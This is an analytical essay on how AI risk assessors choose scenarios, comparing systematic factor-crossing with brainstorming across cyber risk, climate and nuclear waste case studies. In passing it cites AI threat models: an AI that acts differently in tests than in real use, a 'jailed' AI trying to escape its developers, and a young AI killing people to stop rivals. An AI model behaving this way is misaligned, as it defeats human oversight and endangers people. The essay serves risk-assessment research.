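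The realism rule can have the same effect. Hobbyists generally can't attack critical infrastructure today, so the rule removes that pair. Yet the study is partly meant to measure whether AI lets attackers reach victims they couldn't reach before. If the researchers exclude a weak attacker with a strong target as unrealistic, their models can't show AI making it realistic. Such judgements also go out of date quickly. In May 2024, OpenAI's GPT-4o solved 12.5% of the tasks in Cybench, a set of 40 hacking exercises that the study uses to measure AI's ability. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released in 2025, solved about 60%.

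SaferAI's methodology paper recommends including "a few novel aspects" for diversity, and considering which scenarios were impossible before but may now become possible, such as much larger attacks on electricity grids or banks. The four rules in the cyber paper do not include this question, although the uplift rule partly covers it. The cyber paper addresses novelty mainly through two pairs of small and large targets, which test whether AI helps the same attacker take on a bigger victim, but none of its scenarios test whether AI lets a weaker attacker take on the same victim.

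Filling that gap would take only a few more models. If AI raised every attacker by one level, level-3 attackers could do what only level-4 attackers do in the list, and level-4 attackers could do what only level-5 attackers do. The list would then need two more scenarios, one in which level-3 attackers target critical infrastructure and one in which level-4 attackers carry out espionage. The researchers could still give both a low probability, but the models would show how quickly that probability grows as AI improves.

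SaferAI's other safeguard is expert review. Four cybersecurity experts with different backgrounds helped to refine the list over several rounds. They probably caught some omissions, but nobody knows how many. SaferAI has limited evidence that review catches errors in its numbers. The researchers secretly falsified three of the twelve probabilities in one model, along with the reasons given for them, and the reviewer objected to all three. They could test the list in the same way, by deleting an important scenario and seeing whether a new reviewer notices. That test would be harder because the reviewer would have to think of the missing scenario without anything on the page to arouse suspicion.

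### Starting from what the AI system can do

A different approach begins with the AI system instead of past attacks. Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, want assessors to stop going back to the same commonly discussed risks. Their framework sorts the characteristics of a system and its surroundings into four categories:

- capabilities, such as planning or autonomy
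- knowledge of dangerous fields, such as the life sciences
- affordances, meaning whatever lets the system act, such as tools, computing resources and access
- the areas where harm occurs, from a person's health to whole ecosystems

Below these are ten groups and about 60 individual characteristics, which the framework calls aspects.

The framework grades capabilities and areas of knowledge by how advanced they are. If each had nine levels, as those in the published excerpts do, the full field would contain more than 10³⁵ configurations. Wisakanto and colleagues say that nobody can list every way AI could cause harm. Their assessors sample the field by taking one aspect at a time.

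For each aspect, the assessor imagines that it reaches the highest level plausible for the system while everything else stays the same, and asks what harm becomes possible. Wisakanto and colleagues call this bottleneck analysis. The assessor then considers harm from competence, where the system succeeds at something people don't want, and harm from incompetence, where it fails at something they do want. The two can combine, since a system may plan very well but overlook the side effects of its plan. SaferAI's cyber scenarios all deal with harm from competence, because they are about how AI helps an attacker succeed.

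The assessor next turns each threat into a chain of causes that ends in harm, working either forwards from the system or backwards from the harm. She rates the outcome on a severity scale with six levels and a likelihood scale with nine, most of which cover a factor of ten. She then uses a table to convert the two ratings into a risk level from 0 to 9, and records her assumptions and evidence. Broad likelihood levels suit events that have never happened, because a precise probability for them would mean little.

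Bottleneck analysis covers cases that assessors tend to miss when they favor scenarios that have been common in the past. An assessor who imagines a system with the greatest plausible skill in cybersecurity has to consider what a hobbyist could do with it, whether or not hobbyists have done it before. Its weakness is that it changes only one thing at a time. Jackson and colleagues point out that language models' capabilities tend to rise together, so a model that gets better at one step of an attack probably gets better at the others too. A future system is therefore likely to differ from the present one in many ways at once.

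The more thorough versions of the assessment add a matrix of pairs to find combined effects. The assessor looks for harms that neither aspect could cause alone, or that one aspect makes worse. The ten groups form 45 pairs, which is manageable, but the 60 or so aspects form about 1,800 pairs and more than 34,000 sets of three. For combinations larger than pairs, Wisakanto and colleagues recommend collecting known and imagined threats instead of going through every set, so this part of the method relies on brainstorming and is not systematic.

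The thorough versions can also use a list of 26 "propagation operators", which describe how harm spreads or grows. For example, an AI system's diagnoses might be slightly worse for one group of patients. If many hospitals use similar systems, that group gets worse diagnoses at all of them, and the pattern becomes hard to reverse as doctors come to rely on the systems. The operators prompt an assessor to trace the wider effects of a small fault, but they also multiply the possibilities. A chain with three links and one operator at each could take 26³ = 17,576 forms.

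The SaferAI methodology paper calls the resulting choice of scenarios systematic but "potentially overwhelming". The arithmetic supports this objection, and Wisakanto and colleagues admit that the deeper assessments may take too many resources for an urgent decision. To reduce the work, they let an organisation choose a shallow version that stops at the ten groups. Assessors also prioritise the threats that seem most severe within each aspect, decide when they have sampled enough, and record why.

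Both approaches therefore end with people selecting scenarios from a set too large to examine in full. SaferAI makes the choice once and publishes the list, so anyone can count the scenarios it omits. Wisakanto and colleagues leave the choice to each assessor, who can adapt the list to the system being assessed, but two assessors may produce quite different lists. Assessors are also supposed to judge severity partly from prominent threat models in the literature, which could lead them back to the familiar risks the framework was meant to move beyond. Wisakanto and colleagues warn that the categories and examples may anchor assessors and make unusual risks harder to think of.

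For each group of aspects, the framework's report card shows the highest risk level found, not a total. The advantage is that missing a scenario changes the result only if that scenario would have been the worst, whereas every omission lowers a total. The drawback is that a system with a hundred moderate risks gets the same rating as a system with one.

### Six familiar risks in a table of 192

Crossing can also serve to describe risks that somebody has already chosen. Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, proposes seven dimensions:

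| Dimension | Values |
|---|---|
| Intent | intentional, unintentional |
| Competency | the AI succeeds at something harmful, the AI fails |
| Entity | humans, AI, both together |
| Polarity | one agent, several agents |
| Linearity | a straight chain of causes, feedback and cascades |
| Reach | mainly those involved, outsiders too |
| Order | direct effect, consequence of an earlier effect |

Six dimensions have two values and one has three, so there are 2⁶ × 3 = 192 configurations. Chin started with six commonly discussed risks and placed them in the table, instead of going through every configuration. The six were weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, sudden loss of control over AI, gradual loss of control, environmental damage and geopolitical conflict. He chose the first three because leading AI companies already test for them, and the other three because they have distinct combinations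 of values and more people now regard them as credible.

For several risks Chin enters "variable" where a dimension could take any value or hardly matters. Even if each of these entries counts as every possible value, the six risks in his summary table cover only 31 of the 192 configurations, or 16%. His text describes gradual loss of control more loosely, and using that description would raise the count to 40. Some of the remaining configurations may be impossible or unimportant, but others describe recognisable dangers. In the table, every risk that can be intentional involves a single agent and a straight chain of causes. Chin's historical precedent for gradual loss of control is the Flash Crash of 2010, when automated trading helped to wipe almost $1 trillion off American shares within half an hour before prices recovered. It is easy to imagine a deliberate version, in which someone sets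 out to make many trading programs bring down a market. That would combine intent with several agents and a cascade, a combination that none of the six risks covers.

The values also need clearer definitions. Chin gives weapons of mass destruction and sudden loss of control an "internalized" reach, which he defines as consequences that fall mainly on those directly involved. Yet his example of sudden loss of control ends in human extinction. A group that had to judge whether "extinction" and "internalized" can go together would surely have discussed this.

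Chin acknowledges that the six risks are not exhaustive and that other dimensions might be useful. He mainly aims to connect each value with ways to manage risk. For instance, checks on customers' identities help against intentional harm, and maps of how agents interact help when there are several agents. Someone worried about a deliberate market crash, a scenario Chin never discusses, could use the table to look up both measures.

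### How many scenarios are enough?

Murray and Wisakanto are both coauthors of the paper by Jackson and colleagues, whose workshop found no objective test for whether a set of scenarios is sufficient. So neither the short list nor the broad survey is presented as a solution to that problem. The paper's research priorities include methods for measuring coverage and for telling whether an estimate is a lower bound, a central figure or an upper bound.

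They also argue that the answer depends on the decision. A company that wants to know which of two safeguards to build first can often manage with a partial list, if the missing scenarios wouldn't reverse the order. A regulator who wants to know whether the total risk is below a legal limit needs an upper bound, which can't be calculated from nine scenarios. Jackson and colleagues expect the field to need several models with different assumptions rather than a single large one. If the same safeguard comes out best in all of them, that result is useful even when their damage estimates differ widely. But it is weaker evidence if the scenarios in all the models came from the same short list.

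Jackson and colleagues consider coverage only partial even in cybersecurity, which has good taxonomies and plenty of past incidents. SaferAI hopes to extend its method to loss of control, but that domain has no comparable history from which to identify common scenarios, so a rule that favours them can't be applied. Selection would depend almost entirely on which scenarios experts find plausible, so it would be especially important to know which ones they rejected and why.

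Neither SaferAI paper lists the rejected combinations with the rule that removed each one. Such a list would take little work to produce, since somebody has already made the judgements, and the researchers could use it to see what to reconsider later. Jackson and colleagues report broad agreement at the workshop that risk models should be updated in response to new evidence, such as the release of a much more capable AI model, rather than on a fixed schedule. After each such release, the researchers could check whether every combination they had rejected as unrealistic is still unrealistic.

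## Do these methods find scenarios that free-form brainstorming misses?

A computer can list every combination in a table of any size, so crossing the table's values produces more combinations than brainstorming does. But a scenario is of little use until somebody picks it out, sees why it matters and writes it up. Working on the table also takes time that the group could have spent brainstorming. A fair test would give both methods the same number of person-hours and compare the scenarios each group finishes with.

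Engineers have tested a similar question in experiments, though about products rather than dangers. Scenario researchers have also used a systematic method to check a set of futures that experts had already published. The experiments are better controlled, but the checks are closer to what a risk analyst does.

### Engineering students with 25 minutes

In *Comparing Ideation Techniques for Beginning Designers* (2016), Daly, Seifert and colleagues gave 102 first-year engineering students 25 minutes to work alone on an open-ended design problem. Each student used the one technique they had learned, which was brainstorming, morphological analysis or design heuristics. Morphological analysis uses a chart of the functions a product has to perform and several ways to perform each. Design heuristics are prompts that suggest ways to change a design. Judges rated the concepts for creativity, practicality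 and elaboration (how fully the student had worked them out), and rated each student's set of concepts for diversity.

Brainstorming produced the most concepts, while morphological analysis produced more elaborate ones. Once the researchers controlled for the number of concepts, the sets did not differ significantly in diversity.

Students elaborate more with a chart because they have to decide how the product will perform every function on it. A scenario table probably has the same effect. If one factor is how long an intruder goes undetected, anyone writing a scenario from the table has to choose a duration. But adding detail to a familiar scenario doesn't add a missing one to the list.

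The diversity result matters more here, and it is discouraging for morphological analysis. The charts gave no detectable gain in variety per concept, and the brainstormers produced more concepts. Someone who wanted the most variety in 25 minutes would probably have done at least as well without a chart.

The short session favoured brainstorming, however, because anyone using a chart has to spend part of it drawing the chart. *A Study of Idea Generation Over Time* (Lewis, 1972), a master's thesis at the Georgia Institute of Technology, shows how much session length can matter. Groups of two, four or six people brainstormed improvements to a system for storing and handling sugar. The subjects were 144 students in two experiments and 24 executives in a third. Lewis counted the ideas in each five-minute interval, and five judges rated them.

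Ideas came at a steady rate for about the first 15 minutes and then more and more slowly. After 50 minutes the larger student groups had produced significantly more ideas than the smaller ones, but in 90-minute sessions the difference was no longer significant. Lewis suggests that a group may have a finite stock of solutions to a given problem, which a larger group exhausts sooner. The average cleverness of the ideas stayed constant throughout.

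Lewis didn't test morphological analysis, but the slowdown affects how we should read the later experiment. Suppose a brainstormer has an idea every two minutes at first but can't think of more than 15 in all. A second person spends 15 minutes on a chart and then writes down a combination every two minutes. After 25 minutes, the chart user has five ideas and the brainstormer may have ten or more. After an hour, the chart user has 22 and the brainstormer has at most 15. These numbers are invented, and many of the 22 combinations might be worthless, but we can't tell from a 25-minute test which method would be ahead by the end of a two-day workshop.

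Lewis also reviews earlier experiments on whether people should brainstorm together. Groups generally do better than individuals on problems with a single best answer, but people who work alone and pool their lists generally produce more distinct solutions than the same number of people in a meeting. Since the aim of listing scenarios is to find as many as possible, a workshop that crosses factors should be compared with a pooled list from people working alone, which is harder to beat than an ordinary meeting.

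### What carries over from products to harms

As in the product experiments, the method probably takes extra time for harm scenarios, since a group working on any subject has to build a table before it can combine entries. It probably also needs a long session. Other parts of the product experiments apply poorly to harm scenarios.

A designer needs only one good concept, so it makes sense for designers to judge a method by how creative or practical its concepts are. For a risk analyst, the useful measure would be the number of serious scenarios that appear on one group's list but not on the other's. Diversity is the closest measure to this, but a varied list can still omit the worst case.

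The students also can't have gone through the combinations in their charts systematically. A chart with five functions and four ways to perform each has 1,024 configurations, and a student can sketch only a few in 25 minutes. The students presumably sketched the ones that looked promising, so they could overlook an odd combination just as a brainstormer could. The experiment therefore tested the chart as a source of ideas, but not the full procedure of judging pairs and then searching the remaining configurations.

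Factors are also easier to find for products. A cooker's functions follow largely from its purpose, whereas the task of imagining an AI disaster doesn't specify the factors involved. Experts may also behave differently from students. The advantage of larger groups after 50 minutes did not appear among Lewis's 24 executives, though a real difference could easily have gone undetected in such a small sample.

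### The climate panel's forty scenarios

The best-known case of a systematic method exposing a gap comes from climate research. In 2000 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate science, published emissions scenarios for the 21st century based on four storylines, called A1, A2, B1 and B2. The A storylines put more weight on economic growth and the B storylines on the environment, while 1 stands for a more global world and 2 for a more regional one. Six modelling teams turned the storylines into 40 quantitative scenarios. The IPCC described all 40 as equally valid and assigned them no probabilities.

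The storylines came from an approach called Intuitive Logics. Weimer-Jehle, Vögele and colleagues (2020) explain in *Socio-technical energy scenarios* that a group of experts discusses the relevant facts and trends, then relies on intuition to design meaningful pictures of the future. This is more orderly than free-form brainstorming. The two contrasts behind the four storylines resemble the two-factor method, which also leaves everything else to intuition.

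Schweizer and Kriegler (2012), in *Improving environmental change research with systematic techniques for qualitative scenarios*, applied cross-impact balance analysis (CIB) to these scenarios. They scored the published storylines for internal consistency, then constructed a very large number of other combinations of assumptions and ranked them by the same measure.

The four storylines varied widely in consistency. The ranking also showed that the published set under-represented futures with highly carbon-intensive development. Crossing the factors is meant to reveal this kind of gap, because these futures recombine the same factors.

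Schweizer's *Link Foundation 2008-2010 Energy Fellowship Report* gives more detail on the study, which grew out of her doctoral research at Carnegie Mellon University. Some highly carbon-intensive futures were perfectly consistent and stayed so when she changed the judgements. Their emissions might exceed anything in the panel's report. The scenarios with the lowest carbon dioxide emissions, a group within A1 called A1T, were more fragile. They became much more consistent only when she strengthened the influence of global environmental policy on the energy system.

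Schweizer concluded that future exercises should include energy and emissions policies as explicit factors. She had changed the judgements and seen from the effect on A1T how much depended on these policies, which the scenarios had treated only indirectly. The method therefore identified a missing combination by calculation and helped a person notice a missing factor.

### Other explanations for the gap

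The shortage of very carbon-intensive futures in the storylines may reflect the task the experts were given rather than a failure of imagination. O'Neill and Nakicenovic (2008), in *Learning from global emissions scenarios*, explain that the experts were asked to span the range of scenarios already in the literature, assuming governments adopted no additional climate policies. They were not asked for the highest or lowest plausible emissions. Many users later took the range for the full range of uncertainty, which is correct only if the earlier literature had already covered it. If that literature contained few very carbon-intensive futures, a faithful summary would too, whatever method the writers used.

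Part of the gap arose even later. The A1 family originally had two fossil-heavy groups, one based on coal (A1C) and the other on unconventional oil and gas (A1G). The IPCC notes that they were merged into a single "fossil intensive" group, A1FI, during the approval of its Summary for Policymakers. The summary therefore had one fossil-heavy group among six, while the full report kept two among seven. The selection of the British government's AI scenarios in 2023 had a similar effect. Better enumeration can't recover scenarios lost at this stage.

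A low consistency score also doesn't make a scenario implausible. Schweizer describes the less consistent scenarios as unstable or transitional, and infers that they are not as plausible as accounts of long-term trends. That is reasonable for a century of emissions, since a self-reinforcing trend has time to cause a lot of damage. But a world that moves away from fossil fuels has to go through a transition, and how stable that transition looks depends on how much influence policy has in the matrix. The finding about carbon-intensive futures is better supported, because it held when the judgements were changed.

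The case's main weakness is that it has no control group. Schweizer reviewed the scenarios nearly ten years after they were published, with a fresh perspective and newer information. A few experts might have found the same gap by spending the same amount of time just asking what the panel had overlooked.

Her own second study is a practical example of this concern. It examined how high or low American electricity demand could be in 2050. Rather than use a matrix, she looked for reasons demand might differ greatly from what people expected. In the high case, severe climate damage leads people to replace fossil fuels with electricity in cars and heating. Widespread use of plug-in hybrid cars alone adds about 40% to a simple projection of past trends. In the low case, the climate stays mild, and greater efficiency avoids about 40% of the expected demand.

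The resulting range was much wider than the government's official projections. Some of the difference must come from the longer horizon, as the official outlooks ended in 2030. Still, those outlooks assumed little technological change, and a deliberate search for reasons was enough to go beyond them. Such a search is a serious alternative to crossing, because it takes less work and can bring in factors missing from the tables.

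### Did emissions follow the missing scenario?

Schweizer wrote in 2010 that the CIB study had "anticipated" recent global emissions, which were following the highest rates the IPCC had considered.

This evidence is weaker than it sounds. The observations she cites appeared between 2006 and 2008, before she finished the study, so the result explained growth that was already known. The match suggests that carbon-intensive futures deserved more attention than the published set gave them. But if emissions were following the highest rates the panel had considered, the match can't show that the set lacked that future.

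A few years of data are also a poor test of scenarios that run to 2100. Growth in global carbon dioxide emissions slowed from roughly 3% a year in the 2000s to 1% in the 2010s, so checks in 2008 and 2019 would have given quite different impressions of which scenarios the world was following. Even a perfect match in total emissions wouldn't confirm the combination of assumptions behind a scenario. O'Neill and Nakicenovic point out that the panel's scenarios reached similar cumulative emissions by different routes, and that different assumptions about energy technology within A1 alone gave a range of emissions as wide as that of the whole set.

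### How other researchers received it

In *Telling better stories*, a commentary in the same journal, Kemp-Benedict (2012) concluded that CIB should be a useful tool for building the next round of climate scenarios. Weimer-Jehle and colleagues write that Schweizer and Kriegler demonstrated the method's added value for climate research, and list better consistency, more complete sets of storylines and easier checking among the advantages that researchers have seen in it.

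Weimer-Jehle invented CIB, and the article's evidence on the method is a collection of statements about its strengths and challenges, taken from 13 reports by people who had worked with it. These statements are useful for anyone planning a study, but people who chose a method are not the best judges of whether another method would have found the same futures.

In the article's survey of 16 energy studies, those that used traditional methods typically had between two and five storylines. One CIB study had 25, and another used 1,725 for statistical analysis, but each worked out only four in detail. CIB gave the researchers far more storylines to choose from, and a statistical analysis can use all 1,725. But a minister who reads only the four detailed storylines sees no more futures than a traditional study typically offers, though they may be better chosen.

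Lloyd and Schweizer (2014), in *Objectivity and a comparison of methodological scenario approaches for climate change research*, defend systematic methods on a different ground, objectivity. They compare Intuitive Logics and CIB against seven meanings of "objective", and argue that scenarios for climate assessments should meet all seven because the climate exists independently of what anyone thinks. They also consider the objection that objectivity is the wrong standard for the future. This objection has some force because energy policy, unlike the climate, depends on people's opinions.

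CIB's practical benefit for a risk analyst is that other people can check the work. A critic can change an entry in a published matrix and see whether a new scenario appears, whereas with an intuitive storyline she can only ask the experts what else they considered. This is a good reason to use CIB even if it finds no more scenarios than brainstorming at first, because critics can find some of the missing ones later.

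### A table of AI catastrophes with 54 empty cells

In *Classification of Global Catastrophic Risks Connected with Artificial Intelligence*, Turchin and Denkenberger claim that crossing two factors in a table revealed several new risks of AI causing human extinction or the end of civilisation. The first factor is the AI's power, in eight stages from today's specialised programs to an AI that has spread through the galaxy. The second is who or what causes the catastrophe, with ten values such as human error, deliberate terror, an AI whose goals conflict with ours, and several competing agents.

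That makes 80 cells, of which 26 have entries and 54 are empty. The entries include "slaughter-bot swarms" (deliberate terror with robots of limited intelligence) and a cold war between two superintelligent AIs. Turchin and Denkenberger call the entries iconic examples, so they didn't necessarily think the combinations in the empty cells were impossible. A reader can't tell which of those combinations they had ruled out and which they had never considered.

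In the summary of their paper, Turchin and Denkenberger give three examples of "new or underexplored" scenarios: terrorists using specialised AI to make biological weapons, threats from "young" AI, and a very advanced AI that stops. An underexplored scenario may not be new, though. Turchin and Denkenberger complain that many AI risks are "orphaned", meaning that somebody once described them but current discussion ignores them. Collecting such risks in a table and bringing them back into the discussion is useful, but it doesn't show that crossing the table's rows and columns produced ideas nobody had thought of.

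Young AI, which Turchin and Denkenberger describe as the new element in their timeline, seems to be a new value rather than a new combination. An AI at this stage is somewhat more capable than people, is already improving itself, and has to survive until it becomes much stronger. It is short of time, so it might choose cruder methods than a superintelligence would. They suggest that it could kill everyone to prevent rival teams from building another AI, or because a world without people is easier to predict. These ideas seem to come from thinking about the stage itself rather than from combining it with other values.

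The AI that stops is a better candidate for a scenario discovered by crossing. Everybody knows that programs crash, and an AI that runs the world is familiar from fiction and philosophy. Combining these ideas gives a world in which power, medicine and protection against other AIs all fail at the same moment. People could know both ideas and still overlook this scenario. However, the paper doesn't record whether the scenario came from the cell or was placed in it afterwards.

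The table's empty cells could have prompted new scenarios. For example, it has no entry for human error at the "jailed AI" stage, when an AI has turned against its developers but can't yet escape. An engineer connecting the system to the internet by mistake could go there. Turchin and Denkenberger might instead put that case under AI with conflicting goals, because they think most accidents have one main contributor. But they also say that catastrophic accidents typically combine errors at several levels. A table that lists each accident under a single cause can't show these combinations. Adding human mistakes as a third factor would have made room for them.

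Turchin and Denkenberger think their list is probably missing some of the most serious risks, and they left out some items to avoid giving terrorists ideas. They had no comparison group, so we don't know how many of their several dozen scenarios a good brainstorm would have produced.

### Workshops on a chatbot and a kidney programme

Such a comparison would fit well into research on AI impact assessment, in which a team lists a product's benefits and risks and proposes ways to reduce the risks. In *When and How AI Should Assist Brainstorming for AI Impact Assessment*, Govers, Šćepanović and Quercia (2026) tested how AI could help teams do this. They started with 30 structured methods from a collection of foresight methods, a United Nations laboratory and the British government. They kept only methods that considered the future, suited broad subjects, applied to products and not only to processes,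 and focused on either producing ideas or narrowing them down.

Neither cross-impact analysis nor morphological analysis was among the six methods that met all four criteria. Both consider the future and suit broad subjects, so they presumably failed one of the other two criteria. That seems debatable for morphological analysis, which engineers have used on products since Zwicky. It is easier to see why cross-impact analysis would be a poor fit for a team workshop, since even a small matrix takes hours to fill. The researchers excluded both methods as unsuitable, without testing how many harms each would find.

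They kept two methods and used free-form brainstorming on a blank canvas as the control. In the Futures Wheel, a team imagines that the product has become common, asks what happens next, and then asks the same about each answer, working outwards in three rings. The team adds an impact to the first ring only if everyone finds it plausible, so a single sceptic can exclude a real danger. In Empathy Mapping, a team chooses two people whom the product affects and writes down what each one sees, says, does, hears, thinks and feels. This crosses two people with six prompts, making twelve cells.

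Govers and colleagues held five workshops with 28 participants to design the AI's role, and ten more with 54 participants to test it. Judges rated the results on criteria that included how plausible and how unusual the impacts were. Help from AI improved the results for a chatbot companion but did little for those about a program that allocates kidneys to patients. The researchers think AI may be of limited use where a task needs deep expertise. A table could well have the same limitation, since someone who knows nothing about transplants can combine "wrong blood group in the records" with "surgeon relies on the program" but can't tell whether a later check would catch the error.

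The study mainly compared teams with and without AI, so we can't tell from it whether crossing beats brainstorming. Participants used the AI less while they were first producing ideas and more in the later stages. Govers and colleagues recommend that AI offer only hints early on, and step in unprompted only when a team gets stuck or runs out of ideas. The same advice may suit a table of factors, because its categories may narrow what people think of if they see it first. Once a group has run out of ideas, the table can supply more combinations.

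### An experiment that would settle the matter

A direct test would give teams of people who know AI a realistic system to assess, such as an assistant that can read a hospital's records and send messages for its staff. Each team would have one full day, long enough for brainstorming to slow down, and would then submit its 20 most important scenarios. Without this limit, a team using a morphological table could submit every configuration and claim to have missed nothing.

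The teams would work in one of four ways:

| Condition | First half of the day | Second half |
|---|---|---|
| Brainstorming | List scenarios alone, then pool them | Continue |
| Brainstorming, then crossing | List scenarios alone, then pool them | Build a table from these scenarios, reject impossible pairs, read a set of configurations that shows every remaining pair |
| Crossing | Build a table and reject impossible pairs | Read configurations and write scenarios |
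| Brainstorming, then a search for reasons | List scenarios alone, then pool them | Ask why the list might be wrong or incomplete |

Comparing the first two conditions shows whether crossing adds anything once people have had time to run out of ideas. Comparing the second with the third shows whether starting from a table narrows people's thinking. The fourth is included because Schweizer widened the range of electricity demand without crossing anything. If the fourth condition does as well as the second, the benefit comes from critically reexamining the list.

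An editor would rewrite all the scenarios in the same style, because judges would otherwise recognise the ones that came from a table. The judges would merge duplicates and rate each scenario for plausibility and severity without knowing its origin. A team's score would be the number of serious scenarios on its list. For each condition, the researchers should also count the serious scenarios that no other condition found, since a method with a low average score can still be the only one to find a particular disaster.

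A convincing answer would need many teams. For an 80% chance of detecting a difference d between two conditions at the usual 5% level of significance, where scores have a standard deviation s, each condition needs about

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × (s/d)²

teams. If scores vary with a standard deviation of 4 and a difference of 3 scenarios would matter, this comes to 28 teams. With four people in a team and four conditions, the experiment needs 448 people for a day, more than eight times as many as Govers and colleagues had in their final workshops. It would make sense to try the procedure first with language models in place of people, which costs little. But all the teams would then share the same model's blind spots, so a pilot could improve the procedure without replacing the human experiment.

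Judges can overlook dangers too, so a second test could compare the scenarios with real incidents. The researchers could publish the lists, wait two years, and ask people who haven't seen them to collect incidents with similar systems. They would then check whether each incident matches one of a team's 20 scenarios. The matching rule would have to be strict, because a scenario like "the assistant makes a mistake" matches almost anything. Catastrophes are too rare for this test to reveal much about them, but AI products are spreading so fast that there should be plenty of smaller incidents.

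The most informative step would be to classify the scenarios that each condition found and the brainstormers missed. If crossing works as its supporters expect, most of these scenarios should be new combinations of values that the brainstormers also mentioned. If most instead contain a new value or factor, the benefit comes from having to fill in a table, and people could stop before the computer generates every combination.

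## Which scenarios can never appear in the box?

A table can't express a scenario that needs an unlisted factor or value, or two values of the same factor. An analyst who read every configuration in the table would still miss it. Pruning also loses scenarios, but an analyst can restore those because they were in the table to begin with.

### Four AI failures that don't fit

The invented box of 18 AI failures crosses deployment, autonomy and the main source of the failure. It has no factor for whether the system can tell a test from real use. A system that can tell them apart may behave well in every test and badly afterwards. Each of the 18 configurations includes both systems that can and systems that can't. Judging pairs can't separate the two kinds either, because no pair includes the missing factor.

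When a parameter has only a few coarse values, the table leaves out the scenarios that fall between them. Suppose a company's table includes the share of an AI agent's payments that a person checks, with the values "all" and "none". If staff check every payment, they catch the mistakes, and if they check none, the company trusts the agent only with small sums. The dangerous case may be checking one payment in twenty, which reassures managers enough to allow large payments but misses most of the errors. Two tolerable extremes imply a tolerable middle only if the risk changes steadily from one to the other, so an analyst who considers only the extremes may miss the danger.

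A configuration also usually describes a single point in time. According to a definition quoted in NEA's *Scenario Development Workshop Synopsis* (2016), a scenario may describe either a single point in time or a history. Suppose a developer publishes a model's weights and also discovers that the model can help people make a biological weapon. With two yes-or-no factors, this is the same configuration whichever happens first. The order matters, though, because a developer who makes the discovery first can still keep the weights private, while one who makes it later can't recall them. The configuration also leaves out the delay between the two events and the number of similar mistakes. The analyst can add "which came first" as a factor, but five events can happen in 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 120 orders, so she should do this only where the order is likely to matter.

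The rule of one value per factor excludes failures with two sources. For example, an operator might switch off the monitoring by mistake while the system is pursuing a misaligned goal. To include such cases, the group can make each of the three sources a yes-or-no factor and require at least one "yes". That gives seven combinations of sources instead of three, and 3 × 2 × 7 = 42 configurations instead of 18. Two malicious users acting separately would still look like one, because "yes" doesn't record how many there are.

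### How nuclear engineers try to forget nothing

People who work on nuclear waste disposal have the longest experience of arguing that a list of factors is complete. They plan to bury the waste hundreds of metres underground and must assess its safety over thousands of years, sometimes up to a million. The Nuclear Energy Agency (NEA), part of the OECD, wants the search for factors to be systematic and transparent, to assure regulators that "nothing important has been forgotten".

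Engineers begin with a catalogue of features, events and processes. Swift (2016) quotes the American definitions in *Safety assessment for deep geological disposal of high-level radioactive waste*. A feature is an object, structure or condition that could affect the repository, such as a crack in the rock. An event, such as an earthquake, is short compared with the assessment period, while a process, such as corrosion, lasts for much or all of it. Teams compile these catalogues by searching the literature, questioning experts under set headings, and brainstorming.

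*Scenario Development in Safety Assessment*, by Kuhlman, Bartol and colleagues, describes how analysts turn a catalogue into a set of scenarios. They usually start from an international list and remove entries that are too improbable, do too little harm or fall outside the regulations. They may also leave out a complicated process if it could only make the repository safer. From the remaining entries they build a base scenario, in which the repository works as designed. Alternative scenarios typically start from a departure from the design, such as a seal that fails early, and follow its consequences.

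Programmes that work this way don't write out every combination. Kuhlman and colleagues class the early failure of several barriers at once as a "what-if" scenario, which analysts usually study separately and leave out when they combine results into a final assessment. If one overlooked cause can break several barriers, analysts need a probability for this combination more than for any other.

NEA published the international list in 2000 with 124 entries. In a survey at the end of 2010, many organisations worried that it was out of date, and NEA (2014) proposed a version with 150. Most of the increase came from dividing one category into two. Eleven of the 150 entries have no number from the old list, including soil formation and the way a changing climate reshapes the land. Some of these only add detail to an old heading, so at most about 7% of the revised list was new. The original list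 held up well by this measure, though nobody can count the factors missing from both versions.

A factor can also be in the catalogue but not reach the scenarios. The revised list has an "Other External Factors" category with two entries, one for meteorites and space debris and one for the evolution of living things. Yet Kuhlman and colleagues report that assessments often assume the future will resemble the present, and so ignore possibilities such as microbes evolving to attack the barriers. Tosoni, Salo and Zio observe in *A Prospective Review of Scenario Analysis of Nuclear Waste Repositories* (2016) that the links between lists of factors and the final scenarios are usually not very strong.

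### What would count as enough?

Tosoni, Salo and Zio (2018), in *Scenario Analysis for the Safety Assessment of Nuclear Waste Repositories*, examined 14 assessments from nine countries. They distinguish completeness, which would require every relevant factor and every combination, from comprehensiveness, which requires only enough to reach a firm conclusion about safety. They found no agreed test for comprehensiveness. In ten of the assessments, experts wrote a few scenarios and argued that these were representative. In the other four, analysts used computers to sample many futures and relied on the sample's size.

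One of those four, for the proposed American repository at Yucca Mountain, restores some of what a snapshot loses. The analysts recorded how many times each of six kinds of disruptive event happens, so a single future can contain three earthquakes and a volcanic eruption. However, they calculated the expected radiation dose D by adding up the effect of each kind of event separately:

E[D] ≈ D₀ + Σ E[extra dose from events of kind k],

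where D₀ is the dose if no disruptive event happens. This is correct only if the different kinds of event don't make each other's effects worse, which the analysts assumed. If an earthquake weakened the containers and an eruption then did more damage than it otherwise would have, the sum would leave out the additional damage, even though the set of futures includes that coincidence.

Tosoni and colleagues propose covering all scenarios in which some part of the repository misses its performance target, since the other scenarios should be harmless. To save work, they suggest starting with the worst value of a factor. In their example, engineers simulate the heaviest load on a waste canister, then lighter ones. Once a load of 40 megapascals proves safe, the engineers can skip all lighter loads.

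The shortcut requires that damage never increases as the load falls, but for many factors it isn't obvious which value is worst. *Definition of the data for comprehensiveness in scenario analysis* (Tosoni, Salo and colleagues, 2020) contains the inputs for their study of the Belgian repository that Salo and colleagues later reused. Most values in its table were made by dividing up continuous ranges. In one configuration, changing the cracks from narrow to wide lowers the estimated probability of exceeding the dose threshold from 0.667 to zero. Each estimate seems to come from a few simulations, so the drop may be due to chance. But an engineer who assumed that wide cracks were worse, and simulated only those, would have judged the configuration safe.

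Dividing coarse values into finer ones can eliminate scenarios that matter if analysts also discard improbable ones. With a cutoff of 0.1%, they keep a flood with a probability of 0.5%. But if they divide that flood into ten equally likely depths, each has a probability of 0.05% and they discard all ten. Tosoni and colleagues warn against this. Analysts can avoid it by applying the cutoff before dividing the value.

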